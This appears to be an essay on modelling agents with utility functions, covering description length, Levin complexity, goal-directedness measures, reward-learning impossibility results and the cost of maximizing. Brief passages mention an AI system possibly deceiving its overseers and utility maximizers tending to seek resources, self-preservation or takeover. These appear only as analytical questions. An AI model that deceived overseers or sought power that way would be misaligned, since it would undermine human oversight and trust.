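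This simplicity doesn't show that utilities are a good general-purpose way to model agents, though Tyler thought it was part of what made them so. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe an "anti-greedy" planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Given a reward function that assigns −1 to the action the agent actually takes and 0 to every other, this planner reproduces the agent just as well, and the model is about as short. By Tyler's reasoning, utility minimization would also be a good general-purpose way to model agents.

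One LessWrong commenter compared Tyler's claim to praising a new file format for using only a few bytes more than an existing one, though it stores the same information and has no other advantage. This is a fair criticism of the wrapper. The second inequality strengthens it, because no utility function can be shorter than the agent's shortest program by more than a fixed amount.

But a format can be useful because of what it lets us do with its contents. The umbrella walker's three utilities let us predict what she would do when a new kind of umbrella came on sale, which a table of her past choices did not. Another commenter raised a related doubt about the wrapper. If an AI design could maximize any utility function we gave it, we would want to use that function to evaluate possible scenarios, and it wasn't clear to the commenter that Tyler's construction provided one we could use this way.

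### Shorter than what?

When a short utility function explains complicated behaviour, the planner and the utility function together are already a short program for the agent. So the utility function cannot be much shorter than the agent's shortest program, though it can be much shorter than a table of the agent's behaviour or a program that has to be fast.

A hypothetical delivery robot works in a building with 10,000 rooms, arranged in a 100 by 100 grid with walls between some neighbouring rooms. It always takes a shortest route to its destination, and if two routes are equally short, it prefers to go north, then east, then south. A table of its behaviour has 100 million rows, one for each combination of current room and destination. Each row specifies one of four directions, which takes two bits, so the table takes 200 million bits.

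Alternatively, we can say that the robot loses one point of utility for each move before it arrives. We also need a map, with one bit for each of the 19,800 places where there might be a wall, and a procedure that searches the map for the best route. Even if the utility function and the search procedure take 10,000 bits between them, the total is under 30,000. That is less than a six-thousandth of the length of the table. (Most of it is the map, which belongs to the robot's beliefs. Leaving out the map would make the saving look much larger than it is.)

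The table is faster, because it gives the next move after a single lookup, whereas the search may have to examine most of the building. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) uses a version of description length that accounts for running time. For a time limit $t$, $K^t(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ within $t$ steps. The search program qualifies if the robot has plenty of time, but if the robot must answer almost at once, only faster programs qualify, and they may be far longer. A utility function can therefore be much shorter than any program that does the same job quickly enough.

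### Counting time as well as length

A strict time limit has to be chosen in advance. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a paper first published in 1984, instead combines a program's length with the logarithm of its running time:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{|p| + \log_2 t_p\},$$

where $p$ ranges over programs that produce $x$ and $t_p$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes. Doubling the running time costs one bit. (Levin uses natural logarithms, which only changes the units.) For an agent function, we can let $t_p$ be the longest time the program takes to choose an action.

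The logarithm makes sense if we think about searching for the program. There are $2^{|p|}$ strings of length $|p|$, and running each of them for $t_p$ steps takes

$$2^{|p|} \times t_p = 2^{|p| + \log_2 t_p}$$

steps. So $Kt$ is roughly the logarithm of the time it would take to find $x$ by trying every program. Levin shows that searching through candidates in order of increasing $Kt$ is the fastest way to solve any search problem whose solutions are easy to check, up to a constant factor. The same kind of search lets us compute $Kt$, which is impossible for $K$.

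*Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) gives simple limits on how large or small $Kt$ can be. For a string $w$ of length $|w|$,

$$\log |w| \le Kt(w) \le |w| + \log |w| + O(1).$$

The lower limit holds because writing the string takes at least $|w|$ steps, and the upper limit comes from a program that contains the whole string. For our 1,023-row table, written as a string, $Kt$ is at least about 10 bits and at most about 1,033 bits plus a constant.

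Levin's measure, $Kt$, barely penalizes slow programs. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) motivates the measure by pointing out that a very short program is not very practical if it runs for a million years. At a billion steps a second, a million years is about $3 \times 10^{22}$ steps, which adds only 75 bits to $Kt$. For the chess program that takes $10^{50}$ times too long, the excess time adds only 166 bits. If a practical chess program is a few thousand bits longer, the useless one still counts as simpler under $Kt$.

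Running time also affects the wrapper. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the greedy planner has to run the policy once for every available action, which adds one bit to $Kt$ when there are two actions and about 10 when there are a thousand. A planner that scores complete histories one by one does worse. In our example there are $4^n$ histories for a life of $n$ steps, and scoring each one means running $M$ up to $n$ times. This adds about

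$$2n + \log_2 n$$

bits, or 23 bits for 10 steps and 44 for 20, so the cost of the wrapper is no longer constant.

Armstrong and Mindermann avoid the extra running time with a planner that first reads the reward function's program. If the program is a wrapper around a policy, the planner runs the policy once and returns its output. Otherwise it calculates as usual. This planner chooses the same actions as the greedy one, and with a wrapper it takes barely longer than the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that their result then holds for $Kt$, and even for a stricter measure that adds the running time itself instead of its logarithm. The planner can skip the calculation because the wrapper's utilities never influence the choice, which is what the critic with the hamburger on his car complained about.

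### What a length limit excludes

We can now give a precise version of the claim that an agent has a simple utility function. Return to the agents that live for 10 steps, and fix the planner, the beliefs and the rule for breaking ties. The number of programs with at most 100 bits is

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^{100} = 2^{101} - 1.$$

There are fewer than $2^{101}$ programs of at most 100 bits. Some of them never halt, and some compute the same function as others. Each one that does compute a utility function leads the planner to a single policy. So fewer than $2^{101}$ of the $2^{1023}$ policies maximize a utility function of at most 100 bits, which is less than one in $10^{277}$.

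Without the rule for ties, the limit on size would not exclude any policy, because a utility function that is 0 everywhere has a very short program and makes every policy optimal.

A hypothesis that excludes so much can be tested, at least in principle. Suppose we restart an agent many times and vary its observations until we have seen what it does at 121 different decision points. If coin tosses had determined those choices, any particular policy would match all of them with probability $2^{-121}$. The probability that at least one of the permitted policies matches is then less than

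$$2^{101} \times 2^{-121} = 2^{-20},$$

or about one in a million. A match would be strong evidence that the agent does not choose by tossing coins, and if no permitted policy matched, the hypothesis would be false. In practice, nobody could try all $2^{101}$ programs, so we would have to guess a short utility function and see whether it fits.

A cut-off at 100 bits is arbitrary, and we could use a gradual penalty instead. *Random utility function*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, suggests giving each utility function a prior probability proportional to $2^{-K(U)}$. If one function's shortest program is 10 bits longer than another's, its prior probability is 1/1,024 as large. The entry also notes that one might want to adjust this prior for programs that don't halt, or to stop extremely simple functions from taking almost all the probability.

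The same counting applies to programs that compute a policy directly. Fewer than $2^{101}$ policies have a direct program of at most 100 bits, so this limit is just as strict as a 100-bit limit on utility functions. But the two limits can allow different policies, because a 100-bit utility function is used with a planner that may be thousands of bits long, and a 100-bit direct program is not. "Equal up to a constant" is a weak constraint on lengths much smaller than the constant, so one limit could still suit real agents much better than the other.

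### Simple agents that act at random

An example in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* seems to contradict the claim that a utility function only needs to be slightly longer than the agent. Ngo gave it while questioning the view that most utility functions would lead an agent to seek things like resources and self-preservation. Suppose a reasonable share of an agent's actions are random. Any simple utility function we propose will eventually conflict with one of those actions, so the longer the agent runs, the more complex its utility function has to be, even though the agent is very simple.

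According to *Algorithmic Information Theory*, the average description length of a random output equals its entropy, up to a constant. A fair coin has one bit of entropy per toss, so if an agent tosses one a million times, the record takes about a million bits. A utility function that favours exactly that sequence of actions also takes about a million bits.

Someone objected that such an agent is not simple, because randomness is complicated by definition. The defence was that the agent is simple if it can use an outside source of random bits. The objector replied that the utility function can then refer to the same source. This works as it did with the ten-sided die, and it takes no more code than the agent does. Another participant accepted Ngo's argument for utility functions whose input is only the raw actions, but not for those whose input also includes a record of which actions were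 random.

These replies are convincing. Ngo lets the agent use a coin but measures a utility function that can't use it. The agent and the utility function are both short if both can use the coin, and both long if neither can, because we then have to describe a particular sequence of tosses.

An agent that contains a pseudo-random number generator needs no outside source of randomness. Suppose the generator and its seed take 2,000 bits and determine a million actions. The utility function is at most $c$ bits longer than the agent, even though the actions may look as random as coin tosses, because the wrapper can contain the same generator.

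The objector still conceded much of Ngo's argument. He agreed that no utility function for such an agent would give it the usual reasons to seek resources, and that these generators can be very short. He suspected that some search algorithms are even shorter, but guessed that they have a higher $Kt$, which he thought was probably a better measure for agents. If he is right, an agent that acts aimlessly could count as simpler than one that searches for a way to achieve a goal, though nobody in the exchange tried to prove this.

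### The choice of language

All these program lengths depend on the programming language. If a program in language $L_2$ produces $x$, we can run it in $L_1$ by adding an interpreter, so

$$K_{L_1}(x) \le K_{L_2}(x) + c_{12},$$

where $c_{12}$ is the length of an interpreter for $L_2$ written in $L_1$. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) gives the example of a Python interpreter written in C++. The constant is the same for every $x$, but it need not be small. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it can be arbitrarily large, and that we could design a language in which one chosen combination of planner and reward function is written as "0" while all the others are extremely long.

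Some conclusions depend less on the choice of language than others. The number of entries in a table doesn't depend on it at all. The results of a million coin tosses remain far more complex than the output of a 2,000-bit generator even if we switch to a language that needs a 10,000-bit interpreter. The wrapper's extra length is a constant in every language. To keep that constant small, Armstrong and Mindermann require a "reasonable" language, in which short programs can do things like apply a planner to a reward function or turn a policy into $R_\pi$. They rely on intuition to judge how short is short enough, and say that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

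The 100-bit limit is the most sensitive to the choice of language. It allows fewer than $2^{101}$ policies in any language, but a different language may allow a completely different set, because even a simple interpreter for one language written in another is much longer than 100 bits. Someone who chooses the language after watching the agent can give it a utility function one bit long. A test is therefore meaningful only if we choose the language, the planner, the beliefs and the rule for ties before we see the behaviour.

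## Why a short utility function predicts behaviour

Once we have fixed the planner, the language and the agent's beliefs, we can use a short utility function to predict what the agent will do in situations where nobody has watched it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave methods for working out a reward function from optimal behaviour. They called the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's introduction to the field, *Learning from humans*. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that a reward function is usually much shorter than a policy and more robust, especially for tasks that need planning.

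### Moving a wall

A robot moves on a grid of 10 by 10 cells. A wall runs from north to south between the fifth and sixth columns, with one gap at its southern end. The robot always takes a shortest route to the cell in the south-east corner, where its task ends. If it has a choice of shortest routes, it moves north or south before east or west.

A table of its behaviour has one row for each of the 100 cells. Each row needs two bits to name one of four moves, so the table takes 200 bits. Alternatively, we can say that, like the delivery robot, it loses one point of utility for every move before it reaches its goal, and then name the goal. Naming one of 100 cells takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits, so seven bits are enough.

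Those seven bits are useful only to someone who already has a map of the grid and a planner that finds shortest routes. A wall could stand in any of 180 places between neighbouring cells, so a map with one bit for each place takes 180 bits. For one robot with one goal, the map alone uses up nearly all of the saving. But the same map and planner work for any number of robots. If 100 robots each have a different goal, their tables take 20,000 bits. Their goals take 700 bits, and adding the map and a planner of, say, 5,000 bits brings the total to 5,880.

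We also need less evidence to find the goal than to fill in the table. Suppose we watch the robot once, as it makes nine moves east along the southern edge from one corner to the other. That gives us nine rows of the table and no information about the rest. But if we know that the robot takes shortest routes and stops at its goal, we can infer that the goal is the south-east corner and work out the other 90 rows.

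Suppose someone closes the gap at the southern end of the wall and opens one at the northern end. This changes two bits of the map and leaves the goal the same. The planner finds a new route of 27 moves from the south-west corner, up to the new gap and back down the other side. In the old table, all 50 rows for the western half are wrong. A robot that followed them from the south-west corner would make four moves east and then push against the wall forever. A wrapper built around the table fails in the same way, because it assigns utility 1 to pushing against the wall.

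Moving the wall therefore tests whether the robot plans. An engineer could have worked out the best routes on the old map and stored them in the robot as a table, without a planner. The robot would then push against the moved wall, and our prediction from its utility function would be wrong. Its behaviour on the old map makes it very unlikely that someone filled in the table at random, since only 100 of the $2^{200}$ possible tables fit a goal, but it can't rule out a table copied from a planner.

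An observer who keeps rebuilding the grid can learn a lot more. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites work on when such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The observer must see everything, and the agent must act optimally and pursue its goal equally well in every new environment. According to the paper, these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

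### Goal-directedness as the best prediction

Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's point that even a twitching robot maximizes some utility function, but proposed defining a system as goal-directed only if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected utility maximizer.

"Best" can mean quickest. Someone with a chess program's source code could work out its next move with pen and paper, but asking which move is most likely to win is much faster, even if the answer is sometimes wrong. "Best" can also mean shortest, in which case a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as a maximizer. The twitching robot is not goal-directed by this definition, because a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly predicts it perfectly. A program that models the world, works out what other movements would lead to, and then picks the twitch would be longer and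 no more accurate.

The length test also excludes every wrapper. A wrapper contains a complete program for the agent, so deleting the rest of the wrapper always leaves a shorter program.

Shah replied that many people without technical expertise predict their laptops best by treating them as if they had goals, yet have no reason to worry that their laptops will take over the world. This is a good objection if "best" means quickest, since the quickest way to predict a laptop depends on what the observer knows. It is weaker if "best" means shortest, because the shortest program that predicts a laptop is the same for every observer, though nobody knows how to find it. One answer to Shah was that the definition is also meant to cover mice, which are goal-directed but not dangerous. On this view, the more powerful an optimizer we need to model a system, the more dangerous the system is.

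Another commenter doubted that the definition helps with more important questions, such as whether an AI system might deceive us. To find out whether a maximizer is the best model of a system, we have to work out what the system does and compare it with what various maximizers would do, and by then we could probably check for deception directly. This objection would be serious if we had to examine all of the system's behaviour, but in the grid, nine moves on the old map were enough to suggest a goal. From that goal we could predict 90 other moves and a route on a map the robot had never seen.

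### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) had already formalized this comparison in *Agents and Devices*. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a thing from its physical make-up and predicting it by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. They call a system a device when we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when we describe it by what it optimizes.

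A falling stone is easier to predict as a device than as an agent, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe as a device or as an agent. AlphaGo's policy network, a part of DeepMind's Go program that can play well without looking ahead, is easier to describe as an agent, because a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

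To compare the two kinds of description, suppose a system has received the inputs $x$ and produced the outputs $y$. Orseau and colleagues calculate how probable those outputs would be if the system were a device, and how probable if it were an agent:

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x), \qquad M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x).$$

The first sum runs over possible devices $d$, and the second over possible utility functions $u$, where $\pi_u$ is the policy of an agent that mostly maximizes $u$ but sometimes makes mistakes. The weights $w$ are prior probabilities. If we start with even odds between device and agent, Bayes' rule gives

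$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_d(y \mid x) + M_g(y \mid x)}.$$

In the general theory, a device whose program is $\ell$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$, and utility functions can be weighted in the same way. A long utility function then needs much more evidence in its favour than a short one.

Orseau and colleagues used a simpler setup for their tests, in which a triangle moved through a maze with four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With four moves and six kinds of cell, there are 24 such situations and $4^{24}$, or about $3 \times 10^{14}$, deterministic rules. An agent could have one of four goals, each of which was to reach a particular balloon. All four goals had equal weight, so the tests excluded complex utility functions rather than penalizing them.

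Suppose the triangle makes 30 moves, and each one is the only best move towards the magenta balloon. A model of an agent with that goal gives this path a probability of 1/31, allowing for possible mistakes. Giving the goal a weight of 1/4 reduces this to 1/124. Random moves would produce the same path with probability $4^{-30}$, or about $10^{-18}$. The device model does well when a system keeps reacting to the same few situations in the same way. If the triangle makes the same move all six times a situation comes up, the device model gives those moves a probability of 1/84, compared with 1/4,096 for random moves.

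The results below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower number means a better prediction:

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Changing goal on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moving at random | 141.64 | 144.11 |

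For the direct route to the magenta balloon, the odds are about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it still looked like an agent's route because that balloon was hard to reach.

Whether the method attributes the path that changes direction to an agent or a device depends on which agents we consider. Orseau and colleagues included agents that occasionally switch goals. Without them, the agent's score worsens from 30.30 to 92.14, and the method favours the device. For the random path, the method gives a 92 per cent chance that the system is a device, but this only means that the device model predicted the path less badly than the agent model. Guessing uniformly among the four moves would have scored 138.6 over the path's 100 steps, better than either model.

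When the weights depend only on length, the odds in favour of an agent have a limit. We can combine a planner of $c$ bits with any utility function of $\ell$ bits to make a device of about $\ell + c$ bits. So $M_d$ is at least about $2^{-c} M_g$, and the odds can't rise much above $2^c$ to 1, however long we watch. The agent has this advantage of up to $c$ bits because the method counts the planner's length for devices but not for agents. Leaving it out for agents seems fair if we use the same planner for many systems, as with the 100 robots.

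Orseau and colleagues also consider weights that take computing time into account. These weights penalize a device that contains a planner, because it is slow, so the limit matters much less. But they don't count an agent's planning time, so everything might look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest a heavier penalty on utility functions, for example $2^{-2\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$. They give no argument for that number, and a different penalty could change whether something is classified as an agent or a device in close cases.

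### How much a goal helps to predict a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also build on Dennett in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, but they score how well a utility function predicts behaviour. They call the score maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

To calculate it, they need to know what a utility function predicts. An agent might be good or bad at achieving its goal, so they consider every level of success. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything more about the agent. Then they choose the level that best predicts what the agent does, and compare the prediction with random guessing. In environments like the grid, this amounts to

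$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; E_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t} \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{k}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's actual policy, $a_t$ is its action in state $s_t$, and $k$ is the number of available actions. The policy $\pi_\beta$ is Boltzmann-rational, and a higher $\beta$ makes it choose better actions more reliably.

Suppose there is cheese to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The predicted chance of moving towards the cheese is

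$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}},$$

which equals 0.8 when $\beta = \ln 2$. The average log-probability of the mouse's move is then $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$. Guessing at random gives $\ln \tfrac12 = -0.69$, so the mouse's score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

These scores also measure how much knowing the mouse's goal compresses a record of its moves. A score of 0.69 saves one bit per move, and a score of 0.19 saves about 0.28 bits. If we know where the cheese was each time, recording 1,000 moves takes 1,000 bits for the random mouse, about 720 for the less reliable mouse, and none for the perfect mouse beyond the description of its goal.

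However, MEG does not penalize the length of that description. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the utility function may depend on the agent's own actions and we allow a wide enough range of functions. They let us exclude the wrapper by choosing what the utility function may depend on, such as the mouse's position or whether it gets the cheese. They mention a penalty on complex utility functions as an alternative.

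Leaving actions out of the utility function is not always enough. If snow covers the grid, every path leaves a different trail of footprints, so a utility function that depends only on the state of the snow can reward any path we like, much as one that depends on actions could. A penalty on length would still help, because most trails have no short description.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while gusts of wind sometimes push it towards the edge. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. In another test, the agent always acted optimally, but they made its task easier by increasing the number of goal squares. They scored it on the reward function it was optimizing and on the best utility function that a small neural network could find:

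| Goal squares | Actual reward function | Best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With more goal squares, more policies do well, so the actual reward function is less useful for predicting what the agent will do. But the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the reward function it was really optimizing. (The network's search can miss the best function, which is presumably why it scores lower than the actual reward function in the first row.)

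The narrower function would predict badly if someone blocked the nearest squares, because the agent would go to one of the others. So the utility function that best predicts behaviour in one environment may not transfer best to another. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that scores can change when the environment does, and suggest that testing an agent in deliberately changed environments might help separate its true goals from spurious ones.

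### How specific is a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In one of their examples, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good, so we can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that is wandering. MEG gives both mice a score of 0. This seems right for a measure of evidence, since behaviour in this grid provides none. MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that a low score does not mean an agent has no goal.

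A more serious difficulty is telling how specific the goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any piece of cheese, or just to stop being hungry. All three goals predict the same path. We could swap the cheese for a different piece, or for a biscuit, and see whether the mouse still runs to it, but there will always be finer distinctions to test. A preference for short utility functions would settle some cases, but probably not whether the mouse wants cheese or food, because the two descriptions are about equally long.

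Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that compete for the same cheese. The best move for each depends on what the other will do, so predicting a maximizer requires game theory, and the computation can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. They also describe a newer method by Everitt and colleagues, which measures an agent's abilities in controlled tests and then assesses how fully the agent uses them. This helps distinguish a mouse that doesn't want cheese from one that can't find it.

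Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these scores only measure how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues would largely agree, since they call their result a subjective probability that depends on the observer's prior knowledge. A model can still make good predictions even if other models also fit.

### A robot that wants the opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a deeper problem for anyone trying to learn what an agent really wants. They first show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof is trivial, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy. So if we know nothing about an agent's planner, we can't learn anything about its reward function from its behaviour.

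A natural response is to look for the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits. But the simplest pairs include some absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. For an agent with the policy $\pi$, there are three:

| Planner | Reward function | What the agent is like |
|---|---|---|
| Always returns $\pi$ | 0 for everything | It wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for $\pi$'s action, 0 for others | It wants to do exactly what it does |
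| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for $\pi$'s action, 0 for others | It wants to avoid everything it does |

The middle pair is Tyler's wrapper. If a pair fits the agent, applying the pair's planner to its reward function produces $\pi$, and a few more lines of code turn $\pi$ into any of these three pairs. So no pair that fits the agent can be much simpler than these three.

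Even if we exclude the degenerate pairs, we can reverse any sensible one. Write $-R$ for the reward function $R$ with every sign changed, and let $-p$ be the planner that does with $R$ what the planner $p$ would do with $-R$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R),$$

so the reversed pair produces the same policy, and it takes only a little more code.

On this description, the robot on the grid hates the south-east corner and is as bad as it could possibly be at staying away from it. The description is about as short as the sensible one, and it transfers just as well. When the gap moves to the northern end of the wall, it predicts the same route of 27 moves. MEG can't distinguish the two either, because it gives the same score to a policy that does as badly as possible on a utility function as to one that does as well as possible. (MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give the former a negative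 score.)

The choice of description matters if we want to help the robot, but not if we only want to predict it. If the robot wants to reach the corner, we should reopen the southern gap to save it 18 moves. If it hates the corner, we should block both gaps. If it wants nothing, we don't need to do anything.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a helper could do. A policy's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Without an assumption about the planner, the helper cannot rule out that the person it is trying to help has this reward function.

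They also argue that a reasonable description of a person's preferences and biases is probably more complex than the degenerate pairs. It would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. This part is a conjecture, since proving it would require a formal definition of "reasonable".

### Extra assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add "normative assumptions", which can't come from observation alone, about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Since people often agree about what others want, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people already share such assumptions.

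In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so they show their cards and the better hand wins. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to have those cards. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win, and think he has them because he seems so confident. Both explanations fit her choice, even though their reward functions are exact opposites.

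Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at the algorithm Alice uses. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. If we could read the algorithm, we could tell whether she wants to win or lose. But we would have to assume that the part labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance, which is much harder to establish for a brain than for a program with descriptive variable names.

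One critic on LessWrong replied that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics. We can change the laws of physics and the initial conditions in ways that cancel out, just as we can reverse both a planner and a reward function. The answer was that simplicity works well in physics, where there is a natural way to separate laws from initial conditions, but there is no natural way to separate preferences from rationality.

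*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, by one of the theorem's two authors, makes a more useful comparison between preferences and physical theories. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one we use. With preferences it does matter, at least to a helper, because the robot and its opposite need different kinds of help. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* goes further and denies that having preferences is a fact about an agent at all. On this view, preferences are an interpretation we choose for some purpose, and they feel like a fact because people instinctively interpret each other in similar ways.

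We could rule out the degenerate pairs for the 100 robots by assuming that they all use the same planner and writing out each robot's utility function separately. A planner that always returns the same policy would then fail, because the robots have different policies. The wrapper would still work, but each robot's utility function would have to describe that robot's behaviour completely. At 200 bits per robot, these descriptions would take 20,000 bits as tables, compared with 5,880 for the goals, the map and a shared search planner. But this assumption does not rule out a shared planner that always does as badly as possible, so we would still need another reason to think that the robots want to reach their goals.

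## What large utility functions cost, and how structure reduces the cost

To use a utility function, we may have to learn its values from the person whose preferences it describes, store them, calculate the utility of particular outcomes, search for the action with the highest expected utility, and check that the function rewards the right things. Some of these tasks can be easy for a given utility function while others are infeasible.

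Suppose Anna is choosing a flat and cares about 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it has a balcony. There are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations of features, and unless we assume something about her preferences, each combination needs its own utility. A phone can store a million numbers, but getting them from Anna is much harder. With the method that gave Bangkok a utility of 3/4, each answer about a lottery roughly halves the range of possible utilities. It takes about 10 answers to fix one utility to within a thousandth, so the whole table takes about 10 million. Anna would need about 60 years to give that many answers at one a minute for eight hours a day.

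More features also make storage a problem. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a robot with beliefs and utilities about 50 independent propositions. It needs a probability and a utility for each of the $2^{50}$ combinations, or about 2.25 quadrillion numbers in total. At four bytes each, they would fill nine million gigabytes.

A program can replace the table, but running it to work out what an option is worth can be slow. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara 2021) describes an investor who can buy a share in a group of trucking companies. If the seller lists what each company is likely to earn, the share is easy to value. But the seller might say only that profits will be high if some route through a list of towns has a certain length. The investor then has to solve a travelling salesman problem, which is known to be hard, to find out what the share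 is worth.

### Finding the best action

Even if each outcome is easy to evaluate, it can be hard to find the best one. In another example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone offers you £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. You only have to say "181 and 457". A utility function that gives 1 to this answer and 0 to all others can be very short, and we can check a proposed answer with one multiplication. But few people could find the answer in time.

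Chess needs only three utilities, such as 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of AIXI* that chess would be trivial with unlimited computation, because a program could follow every possible line of play to its end. If every position offered 30 moves and a game lasted 80 turns, there would be $30^{80}$, or about $10^{118}$, lines of play. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force a draw. Two perfect reasoners who cared only about the result would therefore agree to a draw, or one of them would resign, before the first move. Human players have the same three utilities but don't know which result perfect play would produce.

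Chess has a fixed board, so we need another example to see how the work grows with the size of the problem. Suppose an agent has to set $n$ switches. It first observes a list of conditions on three switches each, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". It gets utility 1 if its settings meet every condition and 0 otherwise. A few lines of code can check the settings against the list for any number of switches, but there are $2^n$ settings to choose from. With 100 switches, a computer that tried a billion settings a second could take 40 trillion years.

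Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT. Cleverer methods are fast on many lists of conditions, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. ("Fast" here means in polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length.) The conjecture that no such method exists is called P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved it, but Camara cites a 2018 poll of theoretical computer scientists in which 88 per cent of respondents believed it.

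The length of a utility function is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to maximize. A wrapper around a billion-bit program is more than a billion bits long, but a planner that recognizes the wrapper only has to run the program once. Maximizing the few lines that check the switches can take trillions of years of search.

If nobody can find the best action, it matters how a utility function ranks the others. This is partly why Subramani and colleagues compare objectives by the policy orderings they can express. They argue that an objective is more likely to be useful in training if it ranks all policies correctly than if it only makes the right policy optimal. For example, if the agent with the switches got a point for each condition it met, it could tell which of two failures was better. Dewey's wrapper can't rank failures this way, because it assigns utility 0 to every life with a mismatch.

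An agent can sometimes avoid the search, because expected utility theory specifies which act to choose but not how to choose it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone walking to the shop for soap, who could at any moment turn round, start running or hum the national anthem. She doesn't need to calculate the expected utility of each. She formed a plan before she left, and if she values keeping to her plans, she can reliably maximize expected utility by following it. Maximizing is equally easy for someone who values obeying orders. But as with the wrapper, these utility functions are easy to maximize because an earlier decision or the person giving the orders has already settled the action.

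### Checking what a program rewards

Checking a table is tedious but takes a finite number of steps. To find out whether a balcony ever makes a flat worse for Anna, we can compare the 524,288 pairs of entries that differ only in the balcony. No general method exists for answering such questions about programs in a Turing-complete language. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. For any yes-or-no question about what a program computes, rather than how it is written, no procedure can answer correctly for every program unless the answer is the same for all of them.

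Turing's result on halting explains why. Suppose someone had a checker that could read any utility program and report whether it ever rewards an agent for pressing a red button. Take any program $p$, and write a utility function that does the following with a history:

1. It counts the steps in the history.
2. It runs $p$ for that many steps.
3. It returns 1 if $p$ has halted by then and the agent has pressed the button. Otherwise it returns 0.

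This utility function always halts and is only a few lines longer than $p$. It rewards pressing the button in at least one history if and only if $p$ halts. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible. So no such checker can exist, even for utility functions that always halt.

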